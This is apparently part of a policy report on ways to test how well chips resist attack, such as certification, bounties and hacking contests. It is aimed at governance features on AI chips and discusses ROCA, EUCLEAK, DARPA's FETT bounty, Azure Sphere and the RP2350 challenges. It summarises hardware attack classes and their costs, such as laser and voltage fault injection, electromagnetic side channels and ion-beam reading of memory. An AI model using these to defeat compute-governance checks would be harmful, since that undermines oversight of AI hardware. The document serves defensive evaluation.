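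An attacker could recover a private key with only the public key and rented computers. At 2017 prices, the researchers put the worst-case cost at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The attacker had to pay this for each key, so breaking 2,400 keys would have cost up to $96 million at 2,048 bits but less than $200,000 at 1,024 bits. The severity of the flaw therefore depended on the key length, which the chip's user chose.

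About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw, and in November 2017 the government suspended their certificates until the holders updated them.

The researchers, most of them from Masaryk University in Brno, had no design documents. They collected large numbers of keys from cards and software libraries and noticed that Infineon's had an odd distribution. An evaluator with access to the design could have seen the pattern directly, but would have had to recognise it as a weakness. The result suggests that access to the design matters less than having someone examine the product in the right way, which is a reason to let more people examine it.

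### EUCLEAK: a side channel that about 80 evaluations missed

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on another part of Infineon's library. The library made digital signatures with ECDSA, a method that needs a new secret number for each signature. One step of the calculation took slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during that step and used the measurements to recover the private key. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels.

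Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity. His equipment cost about €10,000. An attacker had to have the device for some minutes and open its case to get a probe near the chip. The attacker usually also needed the account's password to log in with the copied key. These are substantial obstacles for someone attacking a login token, but the owner of an AI chip who wanted to extract its location key would face only one of these, the cost of the equipment.

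Roche learned how the library worked by studying a programmable card with a similar Infineon chip, then moved on to the YubiKey. ENISA calls such a card a "sibling product" and tells laboratories in its rules to account for attackers who might use one.

Repeating the attack was harder than the scoring rules assume. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security consultancy NCC Group to reproduce the two-year project in two weeks. Kondziela's team couldn't get the commercial probe in time, so it made one from a thin cable and a loop of wire half a millimetre across. The team captured the signal and could see the features that leak the key, but ran out of time before recovering the key. Kondziela called this a success, which is fair as a demonstration of cheap equipment. The attempt also shows that a published paper doesn't give the second attacker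 the complete script that ENISA's scoring assumes.

The flaw can be put through ENISA's table. This rough scoring errs in the chip's favour:

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months: 6 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
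| Special test samples | Sibling product, "restricted": 2 | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | 16 | 12 |

The total is 28, three points short of the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Two years of research adds only one point more than six weeks would, because the scale for time stops at four months. A certification body could reach 32 if it decided that both phases needed experts in several different fields, so the verdict could depend on that one judgement. Later events suggest that the BSI didn't reach that conclusion. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products with BSI certificates apparently had the flaw, and they had to be recertified because they met the criteria only with updated software.

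If the eighty evaluations had been independent and each had had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95^80, or about 1.7%. It is therefore likely that each evaluation had less than a 5% chance of finding it, or that the evaluations were not independent.

The second explanation is probably at least partly right. When a laboratory evaluates a product built on a certified chip, it relies on the earlier certification for the chip's properties. ENISA tells evaluators not to use their test software to repeat the earlier work. This saves a great deal of money, but a flaw that the first laboratory misses can end up in many certified products without anyone looking for it again.

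### Certificates and vulnerabilities in bulk

Two flaws at one company are weak evidence about certification in general. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues studied certified products more broadly in *sec-certs* (2024), a project from the same Brno university as the ROCA research. Their software reads tens of thousands of documents from Common Criteria and from FIPS 140, a North American standard for cryptographic modules. It identifies each product and what its evaluators checked, then matches the products to entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

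The researchers found that some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities on average. This is mild evidence that at least part of the certification process is related to security. It isn't evidence that the requirements caused the difference, because a vendor that accepts demanding requirements may be more careful anyway, and simple products such as smartcards tend to get stricter evaluations than large software products.

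As with any count of reported flaws, the number in the database depends partly on how many people looked, and the database contains far fewer physical attacks on chips than software bugs. Matching certified products to database entries is also imperfect, because vendors and the database often use different names for the same product. The data could help a regulator find which certified products contain a component newly found to be flawed, but not determine which of two AI chips costs more to attack.

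*Chain of Trust*, a companion study by the group, mapped how certified products refer to one another and found about a dozen certified components on which at least a tenth of all certified products relied. The ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities spread through shared components, and the same could happen with AI chips if several vendors license one security module. Their products would then be equally strong in that part, and a flaw in it would affect them all.

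### How far certification's defence holds

A later break doesn't show that the original score was wrong, because equipment gets cheaper and researchers publish new techniques. Under ENISA's rules, once a certification body decides that a new kind of attack has become established, laboratories stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. An attack that scored 31 when it was new might score in the low twenties a few years later, although the chip hasn't changed. A certificate therefore describes a chip's resistance at the time of evaluation, and a regulator comparing two vendors should check that their evaluations are of similar age.

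This defence works less well for the two Infineon flaws. The mathematics behind ROCA dates from 1996, and the keys were weak from the day the chips made them. EUCLEAK exploited a kind of timing leak that academic researchers knew about well before 2024. Neither attack required a new machine or a new branch of mathematics. The laboratories may have correctly scored every attack they tried, but they didn't try, or didn't complete, the attacks that would have revealed these flaws. The reliability of a "High" rating therefore depends on which attacks the laboratory tried.

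Whether the laboratory was at fault also doesn't matter to a buyer, because a smuggler can use an attack discovered after certification just as well as one already known. The regulator wants to know how hard the chip is to defeat now.

Certification's other defence, which is harder to answer, is that nobody publishes the attacks that laboratories found and vendors fixed before a product went on sale. ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because laboratories missed them. The public record does not show whether the same laboratories caught fifty comparable flaws in those years or only two. If they caught fifty, they did valuable work, and the low catch rate for EUCLEAK would not indicate their catch rate for flaws in general. If they caught two, certification looks much weaker.

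Certification bodies could largely settle this without exposing any vendor by publishing yearly totals, sorted by type, of the attacks that scored below the required level on a first attempt. Until they do, the defence supports giving certification the benefit of the doubt as a way to improve products. It doesn't help compare vendors, because a certificate doesn't show how many fixes a vendor needed to get it.

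### Equal-effort tests

In an equal-effort test, the same team spends similar time on each vendor's product. Unlike a bounty, this controls how much effort goes into each product. The organiser also reports what the team achieved, whereas a certificate gives only a level. Some certification schemes are already close to this. PSA Certified (2022), a scheme for chips in connected devices, scores attacks by nearly the same factors as ENISA and gives the laboratory a fixed amount of time. Publishing the scores would bring it much closer to a comparison between vendors.

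In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a similar review of electronic voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Laboratories had tested all three against federal standards, and the state had approved them. The University of California organised teams to read the source code and "red teams" to attack the machines. The red teams got past the physical and software protections of all three systems. That August, Bowen withdrew the approvals and granted new ones with strict conditions.

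The red teams had only about five weeks. Matt Bishop, who led that part of the review, described the results as a lower bound because the teams felt they had missed things. Their quick success with ordinary techniques is a stronger objection to the earlier approvals than ROCA is to Infineon's certificates, because years of progress in attack methods can't explain it. It is a weaker objection than ROCA to Common Criteria, because the federal voting standards of the time were mostly about reliability and accuracy and didn't require a laboratory to attack the machines as an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation does.

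Vendors complained that the testers had unrestricted access, which a voter or poll worker would not have. That was a reasonable point about elections, where officials guard the machines, but it wouldn't apply to AI chips owned by a smuggler, who would have unrestricted access to them.

The review was less useful for comparing vendors. One red team attacked both the Diebold and Hart systems while another attacked Sequoia's, so any difference between Sequoia and the other two could have come from the teams rather than the systems. Because every system failed, distinguishing their security would have required a record of how long each break took and what it required.

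The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded the time and cost of each attack on a much simpler product, the tamper-evident seal. These seals go on cargo containers, medicine bottles and nuclear material, and are supposed to show whether anyone has opened them. Roger Johnston and his colleagues on the team tried to open and reseal hundreds of kinds without leaving visible signs.

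For 244 kinds of seal, they reported these medians:

| Measure | Median |
|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 |
| Time for a practised person to defeat one seal | 43 seconds |
| Cost of materials for each further seal | 9 cents |

The top two rows are development cost and the bottom two are per-device cost, which is the breakdown a regulator would want for AI chips. The average time to devise an attack was over two hours, more than ten times the median, so a few seals were much harder to defeat than the rest. Johnston also found that expensive and electronic seals were often not much harder to defeat than cheap ones, so buyers couldn't judge a seal's security by its price.

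The team members were unusually good at tampering with seals, and they judged for themselves whether an inspector would notice. Both facts probably make the seals look weaker than they would be against an average thief. These biases matter less for ranking the seals, as long as they affect all of them about equally.

An equal-effort test of AI chips would take far longer, and the results would be noisy. Under the constant-rate model, one can work out how much longer one product must last, on average, before the difference is significant at the 5% level:

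| Independent breaks of each product | Ratio of average break times needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
| 3 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 |

If a team breaks one vendor's chip in a week and another's in six months, the 26-fold difference could still be luck. Three separate breaks of each chip would be enough to detect a tenfold difference fairly reliably. The contest organiser could get them by setting several targets on each chip, such as loading unapproved firmware, extracting the attestation key and falsifying a location report. The targets would have to be different enough that one flaw didn't let an attacker reach all of them.

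The order of testing matters too, because a team improves with practice, so the chip it tests later will look weaker. Having two teams test the chips in opposite orders would largely cancel this out. It would also show how much the results depend on the team. A team that specialises in lasers, for example, may do well against one design and poorly against another for reasons unrelated to the designs' overall security.

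Los Alamos could test hundreds of seals because a typical one took minutes to defeat. If a skilled team needs four months to break a chip, three breaks on each of three vendors' chips would take 36 team-months. A tenth of that effort would probably produce no breaks.

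## DARPA's bounty on experimental secure processors

In 2020, DARPA let several hundred outsiders attack experimental processors from four research teams. The programme, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), met several requirements for a comparison between vendors. The designs ran on the same kind of hardware, attackers reached them through the same website, and the organisers reported how many hours the attackers worked.

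The processors came from a research programme that DARPA started in 2017. Vendors normally patch software flaws one at a time, after somebody finds them. DARPA wanted hardware that would stop attackers from exploiting whole classes of flaw, even in unpatched software (DARPA, 2020). The teams therefore ran deliberately flawed software on their processors, and attackers had to get past the hardware's protections to exploit it.

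### Four ways to protect flawed software

Many of these attacks exploit errors in how programs use memory. A program finds its data with pointers, which on an ordinary processor contain only an address. A buggy program can write past the end of the space it reserved and overwrite whatever comes next. An attacker who controls the overflowing data can often take over the program.

DARPA (2020) described the designs when the bounty opened:

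| Design | Team | Attack it should stop | Demonstration software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | University of Cambridge and SRI International | Access to memory outside a pointer's permitted range | Voter registration database |
| Morpheus | University of Michigan | Takeover of a program by a remote attacker | Medical database |
| HARD | Lockheed Martin | Sequences of instructions that look like an attack | Voter registration database; update program for small devices |
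| Sanctum | MIT | Access to a protected program's memory, even by the operating system | Password manager and encryption keys |

CHERI adds an address range and a set of permissions to each pointer, and the processor blocks any access that goes beyond them. HARD has extra circuits that monitor the main processor's instructions and raise an alarm. Sanctum runs sensitive programs in enclaves, isolated regions of memory that a small piece of firmware sets up and protects.

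Morpheus encrypts code and pointers so that an attacker doesn't know what to write. DARPA and the university described a processor that reshuffles this information 20 times a second. The version in the bounty was simpler. *Morpheus II*, by Harris, Verma and colleagues, reports that this version changed its keys only when the program started or hit an error, and that it left pointers to data unencrypted.

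### Attacking a processor through the cloud

Each of these designs ran in Amazon's cloud on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. None had yet been manufactured as its own chip. Kurt Hopfer's company built the web portal for Galois, the research firm that developed the test platform. In *Leveraging Amazon EC2 F1 Instances for Development and Red Teaming*, Hopfer says that a researcher clicked a button to start a processor of the chosen design, and that up to 200 could run at once. Galois had previously bought its own FPGA boards, which took six to eight weeks to arrive.

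This arrangement removes two of the obstacles to a chip prize, because researchers don't have to buy the hardware and can't ruin it. Everyone who picks a given design also gets an identical copy.

DARPA limited who could take part. The security company Synack supplied researchers it had already vetted and held a qualifying contest for newcomers. More than 500 people registered for the contest, and 24 qualified.

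Galois also built baseline processors without the new protections, and its platform could run either kind. Comparing attacks on the two kinds would show how much of the difficulty comes from the protections. For example, if attackers needed 20 hours per flaw on the baseline and 1,300 on a protected version, the protection would have raised the effort 65-fold. DARPA's published results include no rate for the baseline.

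The Michigan team did make such a comparison for one class of attack, in which a remote attacker guesses where useful fragments of code are. Harris and colleagues estimated that finding one fragment would take about 57,500 guesses, or ten days, on an unprotected prototype, and about four billion guesses, or nearly 2,000 years, with encryption on. Most of that time is spent restarting a slow prototype after each wrong guess. With instant restarts, the four billion guesses would take about 175 years. The ratio of guesses, about 75,000 to one, is therefore more informative than the number of years.

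### Ten flaws in 13,000 hours

DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) gives the official results. More than 580 researchers tested more than 980 processors, a figure that presumably counts copies started in the cloud. They found ten valid flaws, seven rated critical and three rated high on a standard severity scale. The teams fixed four during the bounty, and researchers checked the fixes.

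Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware, its firmware and the operating system interact. Most of the reports came from a challenge in which researchers wrote their own flawed program and tried to exploit it in a way the processor should have prevented, rather than from attacks on the flawed applications that the teams had supplied. DARPA took this as a sign that the protections worked. It is some evidence of that, but researchers may have preferred the challenge that gave them more control over the target.

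Ten finds in 13,000 hours is a rate of about 0.77 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 1.4 under the constant-rate model. At the assumed $150 an hour, the labour cost per find is about $195,000, with a range of roughly $106,000 to $407,000. DARPA's *FETT* summary page calls the 13,000 hours "hacking labor" but doesn't explain how they were measured. If they include time when a processor was running but nobody was working on it, the true labour cost was lower.

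The average also hides large differences between participants. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, the most successful researcher describes finding four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI. If all six are among the official ten, one person out of more than 580 found over half of them. If this researcher worked full time for three months, or about 520 hours, each flaw took about 87 hours and cost about $13,000 in labour, a fifteenth of the average. Singling out the winner afterwards exaggerates the skill involved, since luck also affects who wins. But Schechter's cost to break depends on the cheapest capable attacker, so the average of $195,000 is probably much too high an estimate of it.

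The researcher's account also fits DARPA's description of where the flaws were. The Sanctum flaws were in the firmware that manages enclaves. In CHERI, the researcher studied the processor definition and the compiler with little success, then found weaknesses in the standard software library and the operating system. A governance feature on an AI chip would also depend on firmware, so testing only its circuits would miss a likely source of flaws.

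### Why the designs cannot be ranked

DARPA did not publish how many flaws were found in each design or how many hours were spent on it. According to participants, six of the official ten flaws were in Sanctum and CHERI, and the Michigan team reported that nobody broke Morpheus. The other four flaws could have been in any of the remaining designs, including Lockheed Martin's.

The split between Sanctum and CHERI is weak evidence that one is more secure than the other. If two equally secure designs get equal attention and yield six flaws, the split will be four to two or more uneven about 69% of the time. The researcher also attacked Sanctum first, so the comparison didn't control for how much attention each design got.

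University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021) calls Morpheus the second-most popular target of seven. Harris and colleagues write that 535 researchers tried to break it, but Austin's slides *Morpheus II* (2021) describe 535 attackers "recruited for 3 months", which sounds more like the pool for the whole bounty. A headcount is also a poor measure of effort, since 13,000 hours averaged over 580 people is only 22 hours each.

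If popularity is measured by the hours researchers spent, the second-most popular target got at most half of the total. The table gives the chance that all ten flaws would be found in other designs even if Morpheus was as easy to break as the average other design. The last column counts the top researcher's six flaws as one event because one person chose the targets.

| Share of all hours spent on Morpheus | Hours | Chance of no flaws, ten independent finds | Chance of no flaws, five independent finds |
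|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 1,860 | 21% | 46% |
| 26% | 3,400 | 5% | 22% |
| One half | 6,500 | 0.1% | 3% |

Morpheus may well have been harder to break than the other processors, but the published figures don't establish it. They don't include the hours researchers spent attacking each processor, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

The designs also faced different tests. Each team supplied its own application and wrote its own list of attack scenarios, with larger payouts for harder ones. Attackers could reach the Morpheus database only through a web interface. They had the source code and the tools to build similar programs, but not the exact program file or a debugger. On Sanctum, the top researcher could load code into the core of the operating system, which was reasonable because Sanctum is meant to protect an enclave even from the operating system. A successful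 attack on Sanctum therefore started with access that a Morpheus attacker would first have had to gain.

The rewards differed too. Harris and colleagues say DARPA publicly mentioned payouts of at least $50,000 but didn't disclose individual amounts. According to Austin, the organisers added a "high-value payout" towards the end for one kind of attack on Morpheus. Nobody claimed it, but researchers had less time to try for it than for the original rewards.

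The absence of finds also doesn't mean that Morpheus had no weaknesses. The team ran six attacks of its own, each from a different class, and two succeeded. One read a badly stored password and the other obtained information from an error message. The protections that the team had kept in the simplified version didn't cover either attack.

Better records would have helped. Hopfer describes detailed logs from each running processor, so the organisers could probably have estimated how long researchers spent working on each design, though not how long they spent thinking about it. Equal payouts for the same result and equal starting access would also have made the figures easier to interpret. But even with perfect records, ten flaws would have supported only crude conclusions. If researchers had spent equal time on just two designs, the flaws would have had to split at least nine to one for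 the difference to be significant at the 5% level. There were seven targets, with an average of fewer than two flaws each.

In June 2021, DARPA (2021) released the platform, the baseline processors and the evaluation tools as open source. It hoped researchers would use them to develop a common security benchmark for comparing processors. Vendors of AI chips could use a similar platform to expose a chip's small security module to attack before manufacturing it, without emulating the whole accelerator.

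### Microsoft's Azure Sphere challenge

Microsoft ran a three-month contest that same summer on Azure Sphere, a system for securing internet-connected devices with a chip, an operating system and a cloud service. Azure Sphere was already on sale, unlike DARPA's prototypes. Microsoft (2020) offered $100,000 for running code on Pluton, the security processor inside the chip, or in Secure World, a protected area of the main processor. Participants applied for a place and could get development kits, documentation and direct contact with Microsoft's engineers.

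Seventy researchers from 21 countries took part and found 20 flaws that Microsoft rated critical or important. Microsoft paid $374,300 for 16 reports, an average of about $23,400 (Microsoft, 2020). It therefore bought at least one flaw for no more than that average, which gives an upper bound of the kind Schechter described. A team from the security company McAfee combined a weakness in the cloud service with several on the device, including a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

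Microsoft listed three attack scenarios that researchers had achieved, all from the group with smaller rewards, so both $100,000 prizes apparently went unclaimed. This is only weak evidence that reaching the chip's inner layers costs at least $100,000, because researchers could test those layers for only part of the contest. They needed a working attack on the outer layers before they could attack Pluton or the software guarding Secure World. Cisco Talos, a security research group that took part, reported that Microsoft's July update broke all the attacks researchers had been using for this purpose. After that, they had no practical way to test the inner layers on a running device.

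Talos accepted that monthly updates help protect Azure Sphere's users, but thought the updates had made the examination much less complete. An owner attacking a chip could avoid the updates by keeping it offline. To make the contest a better measure of security, Microsoft could have frozen the software for its duration, or given researchers devices with the outer layers already unlocked.

The two programmes' totals can't be compared either. Azure Sphere had twice as many reported flaws as FETT with about an eighth as many researchers, but Microsoft didn't publish how many hours the researchers spent and rated severity on a different scale.

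### Attackers who cannot touch the chip

FETT researchers never had physical access to the processors. Azure Sphere researchers could have a development kit, but the rules excluded physical attacks. Harris and colleagues also explicitly excluded fault injection and changes to the boot sequence from the attacks that Morpheus II should resist. These are some of the most promising ways for the owner of an AI chip to defeat a governance feature.

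Letting people into the data centre would not have been enough to fill this gap, because a circuit's power use and its response to a voltage dip depend on how the manufacturer builds it. Results from an FPGA may therefore not apply to the finished chip. In October 2021, a year after the bounty ended, DARPA (2021) announced that Lockheed Martin would turn its design into a manufactured chip, which would be a suitable target for physical tests.

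Remote testing is still useful, because software attacks are often the cheapest to repeat across a large consignment. If remote attackers defeat a location check for $20,000, the regulator knows that the check is weak without needing a physical test. If they fail, the result doesn't establish a minimum that an owner with a workbench would have to spend. Two chips could both survive a remote contest even if one were a hundred times more resistant to fault injection than the other.

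## Raspberry Pi's prize for extracting one secret from a chip

Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, ran a contest in 2024 that allowed the physical attacks missing from the DARPA and Microsoft programmes. The target was its new RP2350, a $1.10 microcontroller (a small processor for simple devices). Entrants could open the chip, disturb its power supply or fire a laser at it.

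### One secret, with every protection switched on

Entrants had to extract a 128-bit secret from the RP2350's one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, which holds keys and security settings and cannot be erased. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the winners' joint account, describes the set-up. Each entrant wrote a secret to a chip, turned on secure boot, locked the chip down and installed firmware that blocked access to the secret. Raspberry Pi supplied scripts for these steps so that everyone attacked the same configuration. It also kept a board with a custom secret for checking claims.

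An entrant who can read a secret of this kind has broken the protection, so nobody has to argue about how severe the flaw is.

The chip has two defences against physical attacks that few cheap microcontrollers have. Glitch detectors stop the chip when they sense a disturbance in its supply voltage. A coprocessor double-checks critical steps and adds random delays, which make it harder to time an attack. Specialists had tested the chip before launch, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?*, and one of them, Thomas Roth, helped run the contest through his company Hextree.

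The contest opened in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference where 30,000 people received a badge containing the chip. Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract the secret within 30 days. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of December. It then received four valid entries. The rules provided for a single prize for the best attack, but the company paid each of the four winners the full $20,000.

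### Five ways to the same secret

Raspberry Pi had also paid Hextree to attack the chip, "to ensure that some useful hack results would be available" by January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. Hextree succeeded too. The table combines the results in Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* with the fixes in the A4, a revised chip released in July 2025.

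| Attacker | Class of attack | Fix for chips already sold | Fixed in A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Fault in the power supply to the OTP memory | None | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Supply-voltage fault during a restart | Change a setting | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault during the signature check | None | Yes |
| IOActive, a security firm | Ion-beam imaging of the OTP memory | Store secrets in a different form | No |
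| Hextree (commissioned) | Two faults from electromagnetic pulses | Give up firmware updates over USB | Yes |

Cullen's attack made the chip misread its own security settings and switch on processor cores and a debug port that were supposed to be permanently off. The memory's designers had added a check for power faults, but it didn't work under these conditions. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that chips commonly read such settings at start-up and that attackers commonly target this step, so the weak point isn't peculiar to Raspberry Pi.

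Muench and Courdesses each got the chip to run unsigned code by disturbing one step of secure boot. Hextree used two faults to leave the part of the memory holding the secret unlocked.

IOActive read the memory with a focused ion beam. Its method shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring cells holds a 1. If a random 128-bit secret filled 64 such pairs, about 16 pairs would read as zero, revealing both bits, and the other 48 would leave three possibilities each. That leaves 3^48, or roughly 2^76, candidates, far too many for most attackers to try. Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost) demonstrated" extraction but paid in full anyway, so the count of four winners includes one attack that may still have needed a good deal of work.

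Raspberry Pi bought the memory design from a supplier, and IOActive believes its method would work on all memories of this type, though it hadn't tested others. If so, other vendors' chips that use this type of memory have the same weakness, but it is on record only for Raspberry Pi, which held a contest.

The results do not include equipment prices. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault attacks, lists the cheapest equipment used for voltage attacks on several other chips at about $30 to $300, and Cullen and Muench may have needed little more. Tom's Hardware reports that a commercial laser station costs up to $150,000, a lower-budget one $10,000 and an open-source design around $500. Courdesses built his own laser equipment on what Raspberry Pi called a limited budget. The ion-beam work was done "at significant expense", and ENISA's rules put the price of a high-end ion-beam machine above €200,000.

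All five attacks require physical access to the chip. Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks also require irreversible changes to it (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025, *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix*). Ruining a hundred RP2350s while practising costs $110, whereas ruining a hundred data-centre GPUs would cost $3 million at the assumed price of $30,000 each.

### Estimates that the contest lowered

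After the contest, Raspberry Pi said it had lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults reliably, and how much laser attacks cost.

The detectors failed partly because their designers had tuned them to the chip's normal clock, while the code that Muench attacked ran on a slower one. They also sit at fixed points on the chip, so they can miss a disturbance that an electromagnetic pulse or laser causes elsewhere. Hextree found that even at their highest sensitivity, they missed enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible.

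A detector that misses a few glitches protects a chip less than you would expect from its catch rate, because an attacker can restart the chip each time the detector stops it. Suppose a voltage glitch works once in 1,000 tries on a chip without detectors, and an automated bench makes one try a second. The attack takes about 17 minutes on average. If a detector catches 99% of the glitches that would have worked, the average rises to 28 hours, which is an inconvenience to an attacker who owns the chip. The detector would be a serious obstacle if the chip erased its keys after the third alarm.

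The price of laser equipment also affects laboratory certification. Under ENISA's scoring, replacing a specialised laser bench with one costing less than €10,000 removes two points for finding an attack and two for repeating it. If a chip's lowest-scoring attack used a laser and was worth 31 points, the chip's score would drop to 27 and its rating from "High" to "Moderate". Laboratories can learn of such a change from a contest, because contests give people without a laboratory's budget a reason to build cheaper equipment.

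### One month and five months

In early September 2024, the RP2350 had survived a public contest at the world's best-known hacker conference. By January 2025, researchers had broken the same chip in five separate ways. A regulator who compared it in September with a rival that had run no contest, or a longer one, would have been badly misled about their relative security.

The empty first month was weak evidence even at the time. The contest lasted about 145 days in total. If each of the four winning attacks had been equally likely to arrive on any of those days, the chance that none would arrive in the first 30 is

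(1 − 30/145)^4 ≈ 0.40.

In practice the chance was probably higher, because attacks don't arrive at a constant rate from the first day. People have to learn the chip, build equipment and abandon ideas that fail. Muench called his entry "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. At that pace, he could not have won a 30-day contest. A short contest can reveal only attacks that people have time to develop during it or have prepared beforehand, and nobody can prepare much for a chip that isn't on sale yet.

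Supply was also a problem. In a comment on Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?*, an American reader said he couldn't buy a board until after the first month and didn't want to permanently alter his badge. He suspected there had been few attacks.

Raspberry Pi doubled the prize when it extended the contest, and boards became easier to buy at about the same time. Nobody can separate the effects of the extra time and the extra money, although Muench's account suggests that time mattered a good deal.

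The rules also affect what the dates mean. Under the original terms, the first successful entrant would have won. After the rules changed so that judges would choose the best valid entry, anyone with a working attack had reason to keep improving it until the deadline. Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge may have been* reports that Cullen made his break public at a congress in late December, but he may have had it working weeks earlier. To find out how long a chip lasted, an organiser would have to ask for dated evidence of the first success, separately from the final entry.

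The change had an advantage, though, because the other three winners' attacks might never have become public if the contest had ended with the first success.

### What $20,000 bought

At an assumed $150 an hour, $20,000 pays for 133 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work. Anyone who spent more than 15 hours a week on the chip for two months would have earned less than that rate. Beforehand, entrants had reason to expect even less, because the rules offered only one prize. With four equally good entries, each entrant could expect an average of $5,000, or 33 hours' pay.

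So the winners were not working mainly for the money. Muench, an academic at the University of Birmingham, wrote that he had "plenty of fun". He and the other attackers later published a peer-reviewed paper together. IOActive sells security services and can show the result to customers.

This weakens Schechter's upper bound, which assumes that a criminal could buy the flaw for what the vendor paid. A researcher who accepts $20,000 and a publication might refuse ten times as much to help a smuggler in secret. A smuggler who had to hire the same skills would pay commercial rates, including for failed attempts. The prize is a good measure of what Raspberry Pi paid to learn about the flaws ($80,000 for four, plus Hextree's fee), but it probably underestimates what a hostile buyer would have spent to find them.

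Muench and colleagues have since published working demonstrations of all five attacks online, so attacking an unrevised chip now takes little more than the equipment and some practice. Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350 by July 2025, and most of them presumably carry the original version of the chip.

Hiring Hextree to attack the chip was a useful precaution, both for measuring the chip's security and for publicity. If Hextree had broken the chip but nobody had won the public contest, Raspberry Pi would have known that too few capable people had tried. However, neither company published how many hours the team spent, and Hextree had a head start from its work on the contest.

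### A break of the revised chip

No two of the five attacks used the same flaw. If the chip had contained only five flaws, all equally easy to find, five independent attackers would all have found different ones only about 4% of the time. With twenty flaws, the chance is 58%. The attackers had different equipment and specialities, which also makes overlap less likely, but the lack of overlap still suggests that the chip had more flaws than they found.

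The A4 revision of the RP2350 removed four of the five known flaws. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers changed only some of the wiring layers, which left the ion-beam weakness in place. The company had no plans for a further revision.

A year later, Plin broke the A4 by another route at Ledger, a company in Paris, as he describes in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026). His chip was set up as in the 2024 contest, with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. He used a camera that records the faint light from switching transistors to narrow down where the debug controls were, then changed them with a laser. This gave him access to a test secret he had written to the chip's OTP memory himself, although Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) calls it the secret that Raspberry Pi had hidden for its challenge. He told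 Raspberry Pi about the attack in July 2026.

Plin reports figures that the contest entries mostly lack:

| Part of the attack | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Equipment | About $250,000 |
| Imaging to locate the target | Five sessions of about 11 hours |
| Area scanned for the decisive fault | About 0.006% of the chip's logic |
| Time to restore debug access after calibration | As little as 5 seconds |
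| Chips tested | One |

Attacking another chip would take longer than five seconds, because someone would first have to open its back without destroying it and align it under the laser. Plin had only one sample, so he couldn't show whether the calibration carries over from one chip to the next. He says firmware can't fully prevent the attack, because an attacker can stop the firmware from running.

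On the original chip, the cheapest attacks probably needed a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment. Ledger's $250,000 is only what one well-equipped laboratory used, and nobody had offered a prize for doing it more cheaply, so the two figures don't show that the revision raised the cost about a thousandfold. The only Raspberry Pi contest open at the time was for side-channel attacks, so Plin's result doesn't appear in any contest's record, and a regulator who relied on such records would have counted no breaks of the A4.

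### Removing one defence at a time

That contest, the second RP2350 challenge, opened in July 2025 together with the A4. It targeted the code that uses AES, a standard cipher, to decrypt the chip's firmware at start-up. A side-channel attack on AES may need hundreds of thousands or millions of traces, each a recording of the chip's power use or emissions during one decryption.

Raspberry Pi's code had two main defences. It split every sensitive value into random parts, so that no single part revealed anything about the value, and it shuffled the order of operations, so that the same step happened at a different moment in each trace. Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to the first person or team to recover enough of the key to make decryption practical, on any version of the chip.

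Nobody had succeeded after three months, and Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* extended the deadline to the end of December. When that passed without a winner, the company made the task easier. Its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, from early 2026, let entrants attack a version with the shuffling and other randomisation switched off, and set a new deadline of 30 April, later moved to 31 October 2026. As far as public reports show, the company had announced no winner by early December.

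Removing a defence to make the task easier can show how much protection that defence gave. The number of traces an attack needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the signal strength. If shuffling spreads a step evenly over 16 moments, the signal at any one moment falls to a sixteenth and the attacker needs about 256 times as many traces. At 100 traces a second, an attack that took 100,000 traces and 17 minutes would take 25.6 million traces and about three days. An attacker who adds up the signal over all 16 moments can recover part of the loss, so the real increase may be smaller, which a contest can test.

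The contest can show the value of shuffling only if somebody breaks the easier version. If that prize also goes unclaimed, either the remaining defence was enough to stop everyone who tried, or too few people tried. One reader commented that the bounty was "way too low" for people with the necessary skills.

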